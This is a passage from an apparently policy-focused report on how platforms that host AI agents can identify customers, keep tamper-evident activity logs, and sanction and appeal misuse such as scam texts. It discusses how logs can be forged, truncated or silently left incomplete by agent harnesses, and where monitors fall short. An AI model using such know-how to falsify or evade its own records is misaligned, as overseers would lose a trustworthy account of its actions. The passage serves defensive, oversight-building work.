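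Meunier and Major suggest tying keys to a company or role instead of an individual, and avoiding permanent identifiers where possible. The platform could sign every request with its own key and add a customer code that differs for each outside company, as in the complaint channel. The courier and the bank might still match their records by delivery address.

This protects customers from outside companies but not from the platform, which knows both the customer's name and what the agent does. Split-knowledge designs divide those two facts between organisations. An identity service checks the customer's documents and gives the platform only a code. The platform sees the agent's activity under that code, and the identity service and the platform combine their records only when they have good reason to suspect abuse.

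China has a national system of this kind for people. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, a government service verifies a person's identity and issues an online number, which websites can accept without learning the person's name. An identity service for agents could divide the information in the same way.

The platform would lose some of its ability to recognise banned customers if the identity service issued a new code for every account. The service can avoid this by calculating the code from the person's verified identity and the platform's name:

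code = H(secret key, person, platform)

H is a keyed hash, and only the identity service has the secret key. The same person always gets the same code on one platform and a different code on any other. If the furniture fraudster used one identity to open 80 accounts, all 80 would carry the same code, and the platform could link them without knowing who the fraudster was. Two platforms couldn't use their codes to identify shared customers, so they couldn't use them to enforce each other's bans unless the identity service agreed to translate a code after a confirmed case of fraud. A fraudster who bought 80 verified identities would still get 80 different codes, and the platform couldn't use them to link the accounts.

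The split protects customers only to the extent that the platform and the identity service are independent. An owner of both could combine their records, and a government that runs the identity service may also be able to order a platform to hand over its activity records. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests for records that identify a user. This would protect customers better if the identity service released a name only with the adjudicator's signature, and if the customer later learned of the request. Singh proposes a weaker protection for shared key directories, in which the host verifies a customer but publishes only a pseudonym. Singh leaves open how to balance the customer's privacy against accountability.

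## Keeping activity logs that are opened only for cause

When a courier reports 3,000 false bookings, the platform can trace them to a customer only if it recorded which agent made them. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, calls such records activity logs. Automated checks can work without a log as an agent acts, but the platform needs one to investigate a complaint that arrives weeks later. The log would also hold information about thousands of honest customers, so the platform has to limit who can read it.

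### What to record

An investigator needs to know which customer's agent took an action, and on whose instruction. For each tool call, the log therefore needs to record the customer, the person or trigger that started the run, the agent's version, the session, the tool, the time and the outcome. A fraudster may rewrite the agent's instructions after a scam, but if the platform keeps old versions, the investigator can use the logged version to look up the instructions the agent had at the time.

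When one agent starts another, the second agent's log entries also need to name the session that started it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving each running agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner. The link can fail if an agent serves several people and the log doesn't record who asked for each task.

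Here is one invented entry from the customs-fee scam, first with content and then with keyed hashes in its place:

| Field | With content | With hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | shop4821 | shop4821 |
| Started by | owner's login | owner's login |
| Agent version | delivery-agent 7 | delivery-agent 7 |
| Session | s-3391 | s-3391 |
| Parent session | s-3390 | s-3390 |
| Tool | send_text | send_text |
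| Time | 2 December, 09:05:14 | 2 December, 09:05:14 |
| Recipient | 212-555-0142 | 7be2… |
| Message | "Your parcel is waiting. Pay the $20 customs fee." | c419… |
| Outcome | delivered | delivered |

The hashes need a secret key for the same reason hashed email addresses do. Without one, a thief could try all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers.

| Question | With content | With hashes |
|---|---|---|
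| Which customer's agent texted this number, and who started the run? | yes | yes |
| Did the agent send the exact text that a target has supplied? | yes | yes |
| Did it send the same text to other people? | yes | only if the wording was identical |
| Did it send any other texts about customs fees? | yes | no |

As in the complaint channel, the hashed version works well once a target supplies the number and the text. It is much less useful for finding other victims, because if the agent puts each person's name in the message, every text has a different hash. The hashes also hide less from the platform than from a thief, since the platform has the key and could test guesses.

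Draft logging standards may require too little detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft that requires logs to record the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that the shop's agent sent a text at 09:05, but the platform couldn't match the text to the person who complained about it.

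### Making later changes visible

A platform can make changes to a log detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. The platform calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the one before:

own hash = H(previous hash, entry)

Suppose the log has three entries (real hashes are much longer):

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, shop4821 uploads 40,000 numbers | 0000 | 4e1a |
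| 2 | 09:02, shop4821 starts the agent | 4e1a | b07c |
| 3 | 09:05, the agent sends its first text | b07c | 92d5 |

Suppose somebody later changes "shop4821" to "shop1177" in entry 2 to blame another customer. The hash of entry 2 becomes e3f8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b07c, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

A forger who controls the whole log can repair the break by recalculating entry 3 as well. This changes the final hash, so only someone who had saved the old one, 92d5, would notice. The forger can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for a biosecurity system, therefore recommends that a second party hold both the latest hash and the number of entries.

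Using a secret key for the hash chain helps protect the log against outsiders. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a keyed chain exposed all 500 tampering attempts, which included deleting, reordering and forging entries. But the attackers in that test didn't have the key, and a platform that wanted to alter its own log would have it. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log run by its operator still requires people to trust the operator. The platform can reduce this problem by sending its latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour. It could then secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries, and the hash reveals nothing about customers.

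### False and missing entries

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the platform recorded it, but not that the entry was true or that the platform recorded everything.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. An agent's harness, the software that carries out its tool calls, usually also writes the log. The researchers made one harness omit a model reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed the check in all 28. Another harness, SWE-agent, lost information without any interference. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it rejected replies that contained several tool calls or an invalid one, and logged neither the replies nor the rejections.

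Dai and colleagues detected altered records much more reliably by comparing them with a second log than by having language models read them. They altered 115 records and asked the models to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, while another flagged 85% and 42%. The researchers also kept their own log of the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Their log contained the full text, though. A platform that compared only metadata could find missing or invented tool calls, but not a change in a message's wording.

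Zhao proves that a second record is necessary under certain assumptions, including that the second writer is accurate. Suppose an agent sends three texts but its log contains only two. The log looks exactly as it would if the agent had sent only two, so no test of that log alone can reveal the third. Guilt is therefore easier to establish than innocence, because one well-documented scam text disproves a customer's claim that it sent none, but confirming the claim would require an independent record of every text.

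### Who keeps the log

| Keeper | What it can record | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | every tool call by agents it hosts | its own failures, such as texts it sent after suspending a customer |
| Customer | what its agents and staff did | the misuse itself |
| Tool provider | requests that reached its service | requests it should have refused |
| Independent custodian | whatever the others send it | a missing or late deposit |

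The customer is the worst choice to hold logs meant to detect customer misuse, because a dishonest customer can suppress the evidence, just as it can ignore alerts when it holds the monitoring data. The platform has the fullest view of activity, but it may want to conceal that it ignored complaints. An independent custodian can't tell that records are missing unless it has another source to check them against.

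The best arrangement is probably for the platform to keep the main log, the tool provider to keep a short record of the requests it received, and a custodian to keep only the latest hashes. If the text-message service counts 40,000 texts and the platform's log contains 39,200, the two can find the missing 800 by comparing request numbers, without sharing the content of any texts. Zhao recommends that the tool provider's record contain only the fields needed for the comparison.

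A mismatch between two records doesn't show who is at fault. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a mail server recorded four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record identifies the sender. A platform should likewise investigate a missing entry before punishing anyone.

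Signatures make it harder for either side to change its story. If the courier signs a receipt for each booking, it can't later deny having received the booking, and the platform can challenge a complaint about a booking that has no receipt. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents work together sign their own parts of a shared log. They add that a signature shows that the organisation stands by the entry, not that the action happened.

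### Opening the content

A platform that keeps content can encrypt it separately from the metadata, so that staff who use the log every day can't read it. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. A platform could apply this in four stages:

1. **Use metadata by default.** Software and a few analysts can see tools, times and amounts, but no messages.
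2. **Wait for a trigger.** The platform decides in advance what justifies opening content, such as a target's complaint with a valid label, or two independent warning signs.
3. **Get approval.** An analyst names the trigger and the sessions needed, and a second person outside the investigation decides.
4. **Record the access.** The platform decrypts only those sessions and adds an entry to the log showing who opened them, when and why.

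A small sample is often enough to find other scam texts. Suppose a target reports one text, and the reviewer opens 20 others at random from the same session. Even if the fraudster sent nine harmless texts for every scam text to hide the scam, the chance that the sample contains at least one scam text is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The reviewer has no reason to open the shop's courier bookings.

Reid and colleagues warn that people who receive many approval requests may start to approve them by reflex, and suggest planting known bad cases to test whether they are still checking. A platform could occasionally insert requests that have no valid trigger and count how many the approver refuses.

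The platform can also delete old content without breaking the hash chain. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's hash covers a hash of the content rather than the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content after a set period and the chain still passes its checks. The system also adds an entry for each erasure, so nobody can secretly use the procedure to destroy evidence. But the customer's name, the time and the tool remain in the log, so this doesn't erase everything about a person.

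### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. Zhao notes that for other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute. As of September, two technical standards on logging were nearly complete.

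Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. On a hosted platform, the deployer is usually the customer. A customer that builds its own agent may be both provider and deployer, so a dishonest customer could be responsible for keeping the evidence against itself.

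None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, but the furniture shop's delivery agent, the customs-fee agent, the dating personas and an agent that looks for suppliers of military parts would not. The Act classifies these systems mainly by their intended use, so an agent doesn't become high-risk because its owner uses it for fraud.

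Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, an organisation may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. Chan and colleagues note that agents' logs may count as personal data. A hashed phone number is still personal data if the platform has the key and can identify the person. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data-protection law requires otherwise. A platform therefore needs a reason for each retention period, such as how long targets usually take to complain.

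### How much to keep

Chan and colleagues propose matching the detail in a log to the risk of the agent's work, from summaries to a complete record of its behaviour. They also suggest long retention, because some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running. Reid and colleagues recommend recording every agent's actions, intermediate outputs and messages to other agents, but their report covers failures between agents and excludes people who break agreed rules. A platform needs far less logging than they recommend to find out which customer sent a scam text.

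Storage costs are a weak argument against logging. If 12,000 agents each make 500 tool calls a day and each entry takes one kilobyte, six months of metadata come to about 1,080 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about $22 a month. If logging content as well makes each entry 100 times as large, the cost rises to about $2,200 a month. Staff to secure the log and review requests to open it would cost much more.

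A breach is a more serious concern. If the platform keeps content for 30 days instead of 180, a thief who copies the log gets about a sixth as much. Hashing the content protects the messages, but the metadata can still be sensitive. For example, regular calls to a fertility clinic's booking service reveal a lot about a user.

Logging can also drive away lawful customers, even when strict rules control who can read the logs. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule barred its employees from reading the text by default, but many businesses still declined to use the model the rule covered. Chan and colleagues warn that if outside services accept only agents from approved platforms, customers might have to accept excessive logging because they have no alternative. As one safeguard, they suggest data trusts, in which users' representatives decide how others may use the records.

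These drawbacks are a reason to keep metadata for every agent, but to keep content only briefly and only for agents that can contact strangers, move money or do other things that could cause comparable harm. Some customers will respond by running agents on their own machines, where they control the logs. Chan and colleagues point out that companies that rent out computing power or provide tools could still observe some of that activity. If the furniture fraudster moved the customs-fee agent to a private server, for example, the text-message service would still have a record of 40,000 texts and the account that paid for them.

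## Acting on an alert

When logs or detectors give a platform grounds for suspicion, someone still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a furniture shop's agent normally sends about 60 texts a day, each after looking up an order. One morning it sends 1,200 texts in an hour without looking up any. The shop may have started a customs-fee scam, or it may be warning 6,000 buyers that a cot it sold them is dangerous. The platform hasn't read the texts, so it has to weigh the money people may lose if the agent keeps running against the danger to children if stopping it keeps a warning from reaching their parents.

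### From the alert to a first decision

A language model can briefly explain the alert to a reviewer, giving the usual number of texts, today's number and the missing lookups. It should keep to these measurements and mention ordinary explanations, such as a recall, because a model told to describe harm may exaggerate it. The reviewer then checks the account's age, its links to banned accounts, the share of texts that failed and any complaints.

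Meanwhile, the platform can limit the agent to 100 texts an hour, so that the remaining 4,800 would take two days to send instead of four hours. This would greatly reduce the damage from a scam, but if the warning is real, some parents would wait up to two days for it, so the reviewer needs a quick answer from the shop.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a guide to Amazon's service for renting AI models, describes how AWS emails the address on a customer's account to ask about their use of the service. AWS may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, which could be harsh on a shop that registered with an address nobody checks. A thief who has taken over the account may also control the email, so the platform should call a phone number it had on file before the suspected misuse began.

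An open question, such as "What are this morning's texts for?", reveals less to a fraudster than a question about customs fees would. The honest shop can reply with the manufacturer's recall notice. The platform can check this answer without reading the texts by comparing hashes of the recipients' numbers with hashes of the numbers the agent texted about earlier orders. If 5,700 of the 6,000 match, a recall is much more likely. A purchased list would produce few matches, but a shop cheating its own past buyers would also pass.

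### How sanctions escalate

As described for safety identifiers, OpenAI delays a suspicious answer for extra checks, warns the organisation and, if the requests continue, withdraws access to the model, usually for seven days. If an answer fails the checks, the user sees none of it.

For models with advanced cybersecurity skills, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the activity. It restricts a single end user only after a human review and warnings. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. A customer who needs access back before the seven-day period ends can contact support.

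OpenAI's account-level actions include warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. The company handles suspected account takeovers separately and tells the owner to change the password and replace any exposed keys.

A short delay costs an honest customer little, and a warning may be enough for a careless one. But a week's warning is far too long for a scam that can send 40,000 texts in a day. A platform that hosts the whole agent can act faster and more precisely, because it controls the agent's tools as well as its access to a model:

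| Sanction | What the shop can still do | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the texts | everything, with a delay | remove the limit |
| Disable the text tool | answer questions, look up orders and book couriers | restore the tool and send the waiting texts |
| Suspend the agent | read its data and reply to the platform | restart the agent and repair interrupted tasks |
| Close the account | export its data and appeal | reopen the account and rebuild its connections |

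Each step down the table should require stronger evidence. In the earlier cost-based example, an hour's pause was worthwhile at a 2.4% probability of misuse, while closing an account required 71%. The pause would need more evidence if the texts might be safety warnings. The platform should also be able to skip steps, for example when an agent is copying a hospital's patient records.

### When an agent stops halfway

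Suppose the platform suspends the shop's agent while it is moving a delivery from Thursday to Saturday. The agent has cancelled Thursday but hasn't yet booked Saturday. The buyer has no delivery, and the shop may not find out until the buyer complains. The buyer has done nothing wrong but can't appeal through the platform because they have no account there.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks for agents that have misread their instructions, not for customer misuse. It can stop a conversation when it detects a possible error. The checks run separately from the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the system detects it. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo earlier actions, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume it. A flag isn't proof that anyone broke a rule, so OpenAI advises the operator to have a person compare what the agent did with what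 it was meant to do.

A hosting platform can reduce the harm by blocking new tasks but letting the agent finish or reverse the current one, unless that task is suspicious. It can also hold unsent texts in a queue and give the shop a list of unfinished work. If the shop is honest, its staff can then book the Saturday delivery by phone.

Suspending a whole organisation does more damage. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off about 60 employees of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the notice didn't specify which rule Belo had allegedly broken and offered only an online form for appeals. The employees lost the connections and conversation histories they used in their daily work. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the suspension was apparently a false positive. Belo's chief executive had complained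 publicly, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly without the publicity.

Anthropic now lets members of a paused organisation request a review from the screen where they learn of the pause. It also lets people with banned individual accounts export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. An agent platform should offer businesses a similar export, because a shop whose agent has been suspended needs its order records to serve buyers by hand.

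### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans:

appeals that succeeded = 42,000 ÷ 398,000 ≈ 11%

bans reversed = 42,000 ÷ 11,400,000 ≈ 0.4%

Both percentages are approximate, since some of the appeals may concern bans from before January.

Neither figure is the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest accounts that Anthropic bans. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of wrongful bans or the number of honest accounts, and both are needed to calculate that rate. The 11% covers only people who appealed, and they probably had better cases than those who didn't. The 0.4% counts a ban as wrong only if Anthropic reversed it, but many wrongly banned people never appeal. Some don't know how, and others open a new account or switch to a competitor. Anthropic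 also warns that its replies to appeals are slower than usual.

Accounts created in bulk make the second figure look better, because an operator with 5,000 disposable accounts will usually replace a banned one instead of appealing. If 10 million of the banned accounts were disposable and only one in three wrongly banned people won an appeal, there would be 126,000 wrongful bans. That is only 1.1% of all bans, but 9% of the 1.4 million bans on other accounts.

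Anthropic could better estimate how many of its bans are wrongful by re-examining a random sample, whether or not anyone had appealed. If reviewers found 20 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the estimate for all 11.4 million would be about 228,000. Reporting business accounts separately would be even more useful, because a wrongful ban on one business can affect hundreds of its clients.

### Proving a case without the content

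A re-examination is limited by the evidence the platform has kept. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that when a request uses zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI can't explain in detail what it detected. The customer has to guess what went wrong, and OpenAI has no transcript to check the customer's answer against.

The customer can supply the missing evidence, but may have to give up the privacy it paid for. A law firm might have to show the platform its letters to clients to prove that its agent wasn't sending scam messages. If customers believe OpenAI has repeatedly blocked legitimate requests, it asks them to send a brief, redacted description of the task without proprietary data. A redacted description protects the customer's secrets, but a dishonest customer can invent one.

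A random sample would be harder to fake. Suppose the platform kept a keyed hash of each of the law firm's 3,000 messages. It could pick 30 at random and ask the firm for the matching messages. If 10% of the messages were scams, the chance that the sample would contain none is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The firm would disclose only 1% of its messages, and could show them to an independent lawyer who would tell the platform only whether they were legitimate. A firm without copies of its messages couldn't use this method, so the platform shouldn't treat missing records as proof of guilt.

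A stolen key makes it even harder for an honest customer to prove its innocence, because the messages may actually be abusive. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company reported losing access and suspected that somebody had misused one of its keys. It said OpenAI rejected its appeal without explaining what OpenAI had found. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify these claims, but the company's request for the time of the activity and the identity of the key is reasonable. Those details would let it search its own records for a theft without revealing how OpenAI's detector works.

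### Reasons in Europe and secrecy at banks

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms to give "clear and specific" reasons by the time the suspension begins (Council of the EU, 2022). It must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term involved, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. The service should name a complainant only where strictly necessary.

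Platforms don't have to give reasons for acting against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which probably describes the customs-fee texts. This exception prevents a spammer with 80 accounts from demanding an explanation for each one. But an honest shop would want to dispute that its texts were deceptive, so a platform that relied on the exception too readily would deny reasons to the customers who need them most.

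Articles 20 and 21 give customers of "online platforms" further rights. Customers have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to software. They can then go to an independent dispute body, which can't impose a binding settlement. It normally has 90 days to decide, which is a long time for a business whose agents have stopped. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers only social media and video services, such as Facebook and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

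US banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report, so they have to keep part of their reasoning secret. Besides the risk of warning a suspect, disclosure can discourage banks from filing reports, according to *Regulators Clarify*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

This secrecy covers less than many customers' experience suggests. Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* (2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, regulators confirmed that banks may discuss the underlying facts with the customer and with other banks. The NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions, gives the example of telling a customer that an account's closure may be related to suspected fraud. In Britain, Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that since April 2026 banks have had to give 90 days' notice and a clear explanation before they close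 an account. An agent platform couldn't let a suspected scam run for 90 days, but it could give that much notice to a lawful customer whose business it no longer wanted.

Which rules apply to an agent platform depends on what it does:

| What the platform does | DSA reasons | DSA complaint system | US bank secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores private agents for EU customers | probably | probably not | no |
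| Also publishes customers' agents in a public directory | probably | probably, unless the company is small | no |
| Passes requests to a model and stores nothing | probably not | no | no |
| Transmits customers' money in the US | only if it also hosts for EU customers | only if it also publishes for EU customers | probably |

The DSA defines hosting as storing information at a customer's request, and an online platform as a host that also spreads that information to the public. Storing an agent's instructions and files fits the definition of hosting fairly well. Running a private agent that texts strangers fits the definition of an online platform less well, because spreading information to the public under the DSA means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people.

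*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service and that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure, have features of an online platform. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine but also called it a "hybrid service", according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). ChatGPT must comply with the strictest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) by January 2027. The designation doesn't settle how the DSA treats a business agent that works in private. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA and others don't.

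The bank rule also covers money services businesses, according to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations. An agent platform that only connects to a separate payment company probably isn't one, so it can explain a ban. It can apply the banks' distinction by telling the customer which activity caused the ban and which rule that activity broke, but withholding the detector's thresholds and the complainant's name.

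### Sharing between AI companies

A customer who loses an appeal can move to another platform. Some operations use several platforms from the start, so each provider sees only part of the operation. The dating-app studio, for example, used another company's model alongside Claude.

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement that covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that signed it. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the forum plans a trial with AI companies outside its membership.

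The agreement focuses on large-scale dangers, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and its published descriptions don't mention ordinary fraud or spam. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had also begun using the forum to detect competitors who harvest their models' answers. The companies have less reason to share information about a text-message scam, which harms strangers, than about copying, which harms their own business.

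Cloud companies share some information with model developers too. An earlier wording of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to give developers anonymised results from its classifiers. Such results can help a developer improve its safeguards, but because they are anonymised, another platform can't use them to recognise a banned customer.

Platforms could gain a lot by sharing a few confirmed facts. Suppose the furniture fraudster spreads 80 accounts evenly over four platforms, and all the texts link to one payment page. If the first platform confirms the scam and shares the page's address, the other three can scan outgoing texts for it. One investigation could then expose the remaining 60 accounts, and no platform would have to reveal an honest customer's name.

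Sharing bans is much riskier. Suppose an honest business uses four platforms, each with a 1% chance of wrongly banning it, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of losing all four is one in 100 million. If every platform copied the others' bans, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If a second platform bans a customer only because the first did, the first may also mistake that ban for independent confirmation.

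Platforms should therefore share the evidence and let each recipient compare it with its own records. Each notice should name its source and expire after a set time, and the source should send corrections to everyone who received it. Otherwise a mistake could exclude a business for years, as can happen when a merchant is wrongly added to the card networks' list of terminated merchants.

Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among rival companies to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott, and a large platform might use safety as a pretext for excluding a competitor. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the three companies were unsure how much information they could legally share. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections. Sharing facts about a confirmed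 scam and letting each company decide whether to refuse the customer should be easier to defend than a joint blacklist.

### Liability and the incentive not to look

A platform's willingness to investigate also depends on the legal consequences of finding misuse. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives online publishers broad immunity for what their users post, with exceptions such as federal crimes, whereas Europe's older e-commerce rules protected a host only while it didn't know about the illegal content (Busch, 2023).

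The DSA keeps the European approach. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal material it stores if it doesn't know about the material, or if it acts quickly after finding out. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

This can reward platforms for not looking for misuse. The detector in the first example flagged 131 agents, of which about 11 were running scams. At $50 per review, the platform pays $6,550 to find those scams and must then stop them quickly or risk liability. A competitor that never runs the detector pays nothing and, if nobody complains, keeps its protection from liability.

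The DSA partly corrects this. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection solely because it investigates in good faith. But what it learns still counts as knowledge, so the article gives hosts no added incentive to investigate. Article 16 makes it harder for hosts to remain unaware of illegal material, because they must accept complaints from anyone. A complaint counts as knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the material is illegal. The complaint must also identify where the material is, usually by a web address. A text message has no web address, but the signed label described earlier could serve the same purpose.

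It is less clear what an automated alert proves. An alert with a 9% chance of being right hardly makes a crime apparent. If the platform then learns that two targets have complained and that the payment page belongs to a banned customer, it would struggle to claim that it didn't know. A rule that treated every weak alert as knowledge would give platforms another reason to turn off their detectors.

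Both laws may also fit agents poorly. Article 6 protects the storage of a customer's information, but an agent writes and sends new messages. Section 230 protects companies from liability for information someone else provided, so it might not cover a message that the platform's own software composed. If neither protection applied, a court could ask whether the platform took reasonable care, and deliberate ignorance of misuse would be a poor defence.

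### A duty to monitor

Legislators could stop platforms from benefiting from ignorance of misuse by requiring them to look for it. The best argument for this requirement is that targets can't protect themselves from an agent they don't know exists, while the platform can see the agent's tool calls and stop it. The requirement would also help conscientious platforms compete. Anthropic lost business when it required customers to accept 30 days of data retention and its rivals did not.

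Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids placing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. Such a duty could require every platform to read private content, which would end zero data retention (ZDR) for many lawful businesses. It would also cost small platforms more in proportion to their income, and push some customers, both honest and dishonest, to run agents on their own machines.

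A duty to stop misuse could lead to many wrongful bans. Suppose a platform must pay $2,000 for each scam it misses but loses only $50 in fees when it closes an honest account. It will close any account with a probability of misuse above 50 ÷ 2,050, or 2.4%. Alerts with 9% precision are well above that threshold, so the platform would close the accounts of about 120 honest customers to stop 11 scams. If it also had to pay the $5,000 that each wrongful closure costs an honest customer, the threshold would rise to about 72%. The duty should therefore come with compensation, or at least a quick appeal, for customers the platform wrongly bans.

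A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would apply only to high-risk agents, meaning those that can contact strangers, move money or cause comparable harm. It could require platforms to know who controls these agents, check their execution metadata, accept complaints from outsiders and act on specific evidence, but it wouldn't require anyone to read content. A platform would be liable for failing to take these steps, but not for every scam that got past them.

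Banks' experience suggests that some platforms would comply with such a duty only on paper unless somebody inspected them. A regulator could test them as Findley and colleagues tested the firms that sell companies. Its inspectors could open accounts on several platforms, send imitation scam texts to phones they controlled, and file complaints from those phones. They could also run a genuine-looking product recall, then record how long each platform took to stop the scam and whether it let the recall continue.
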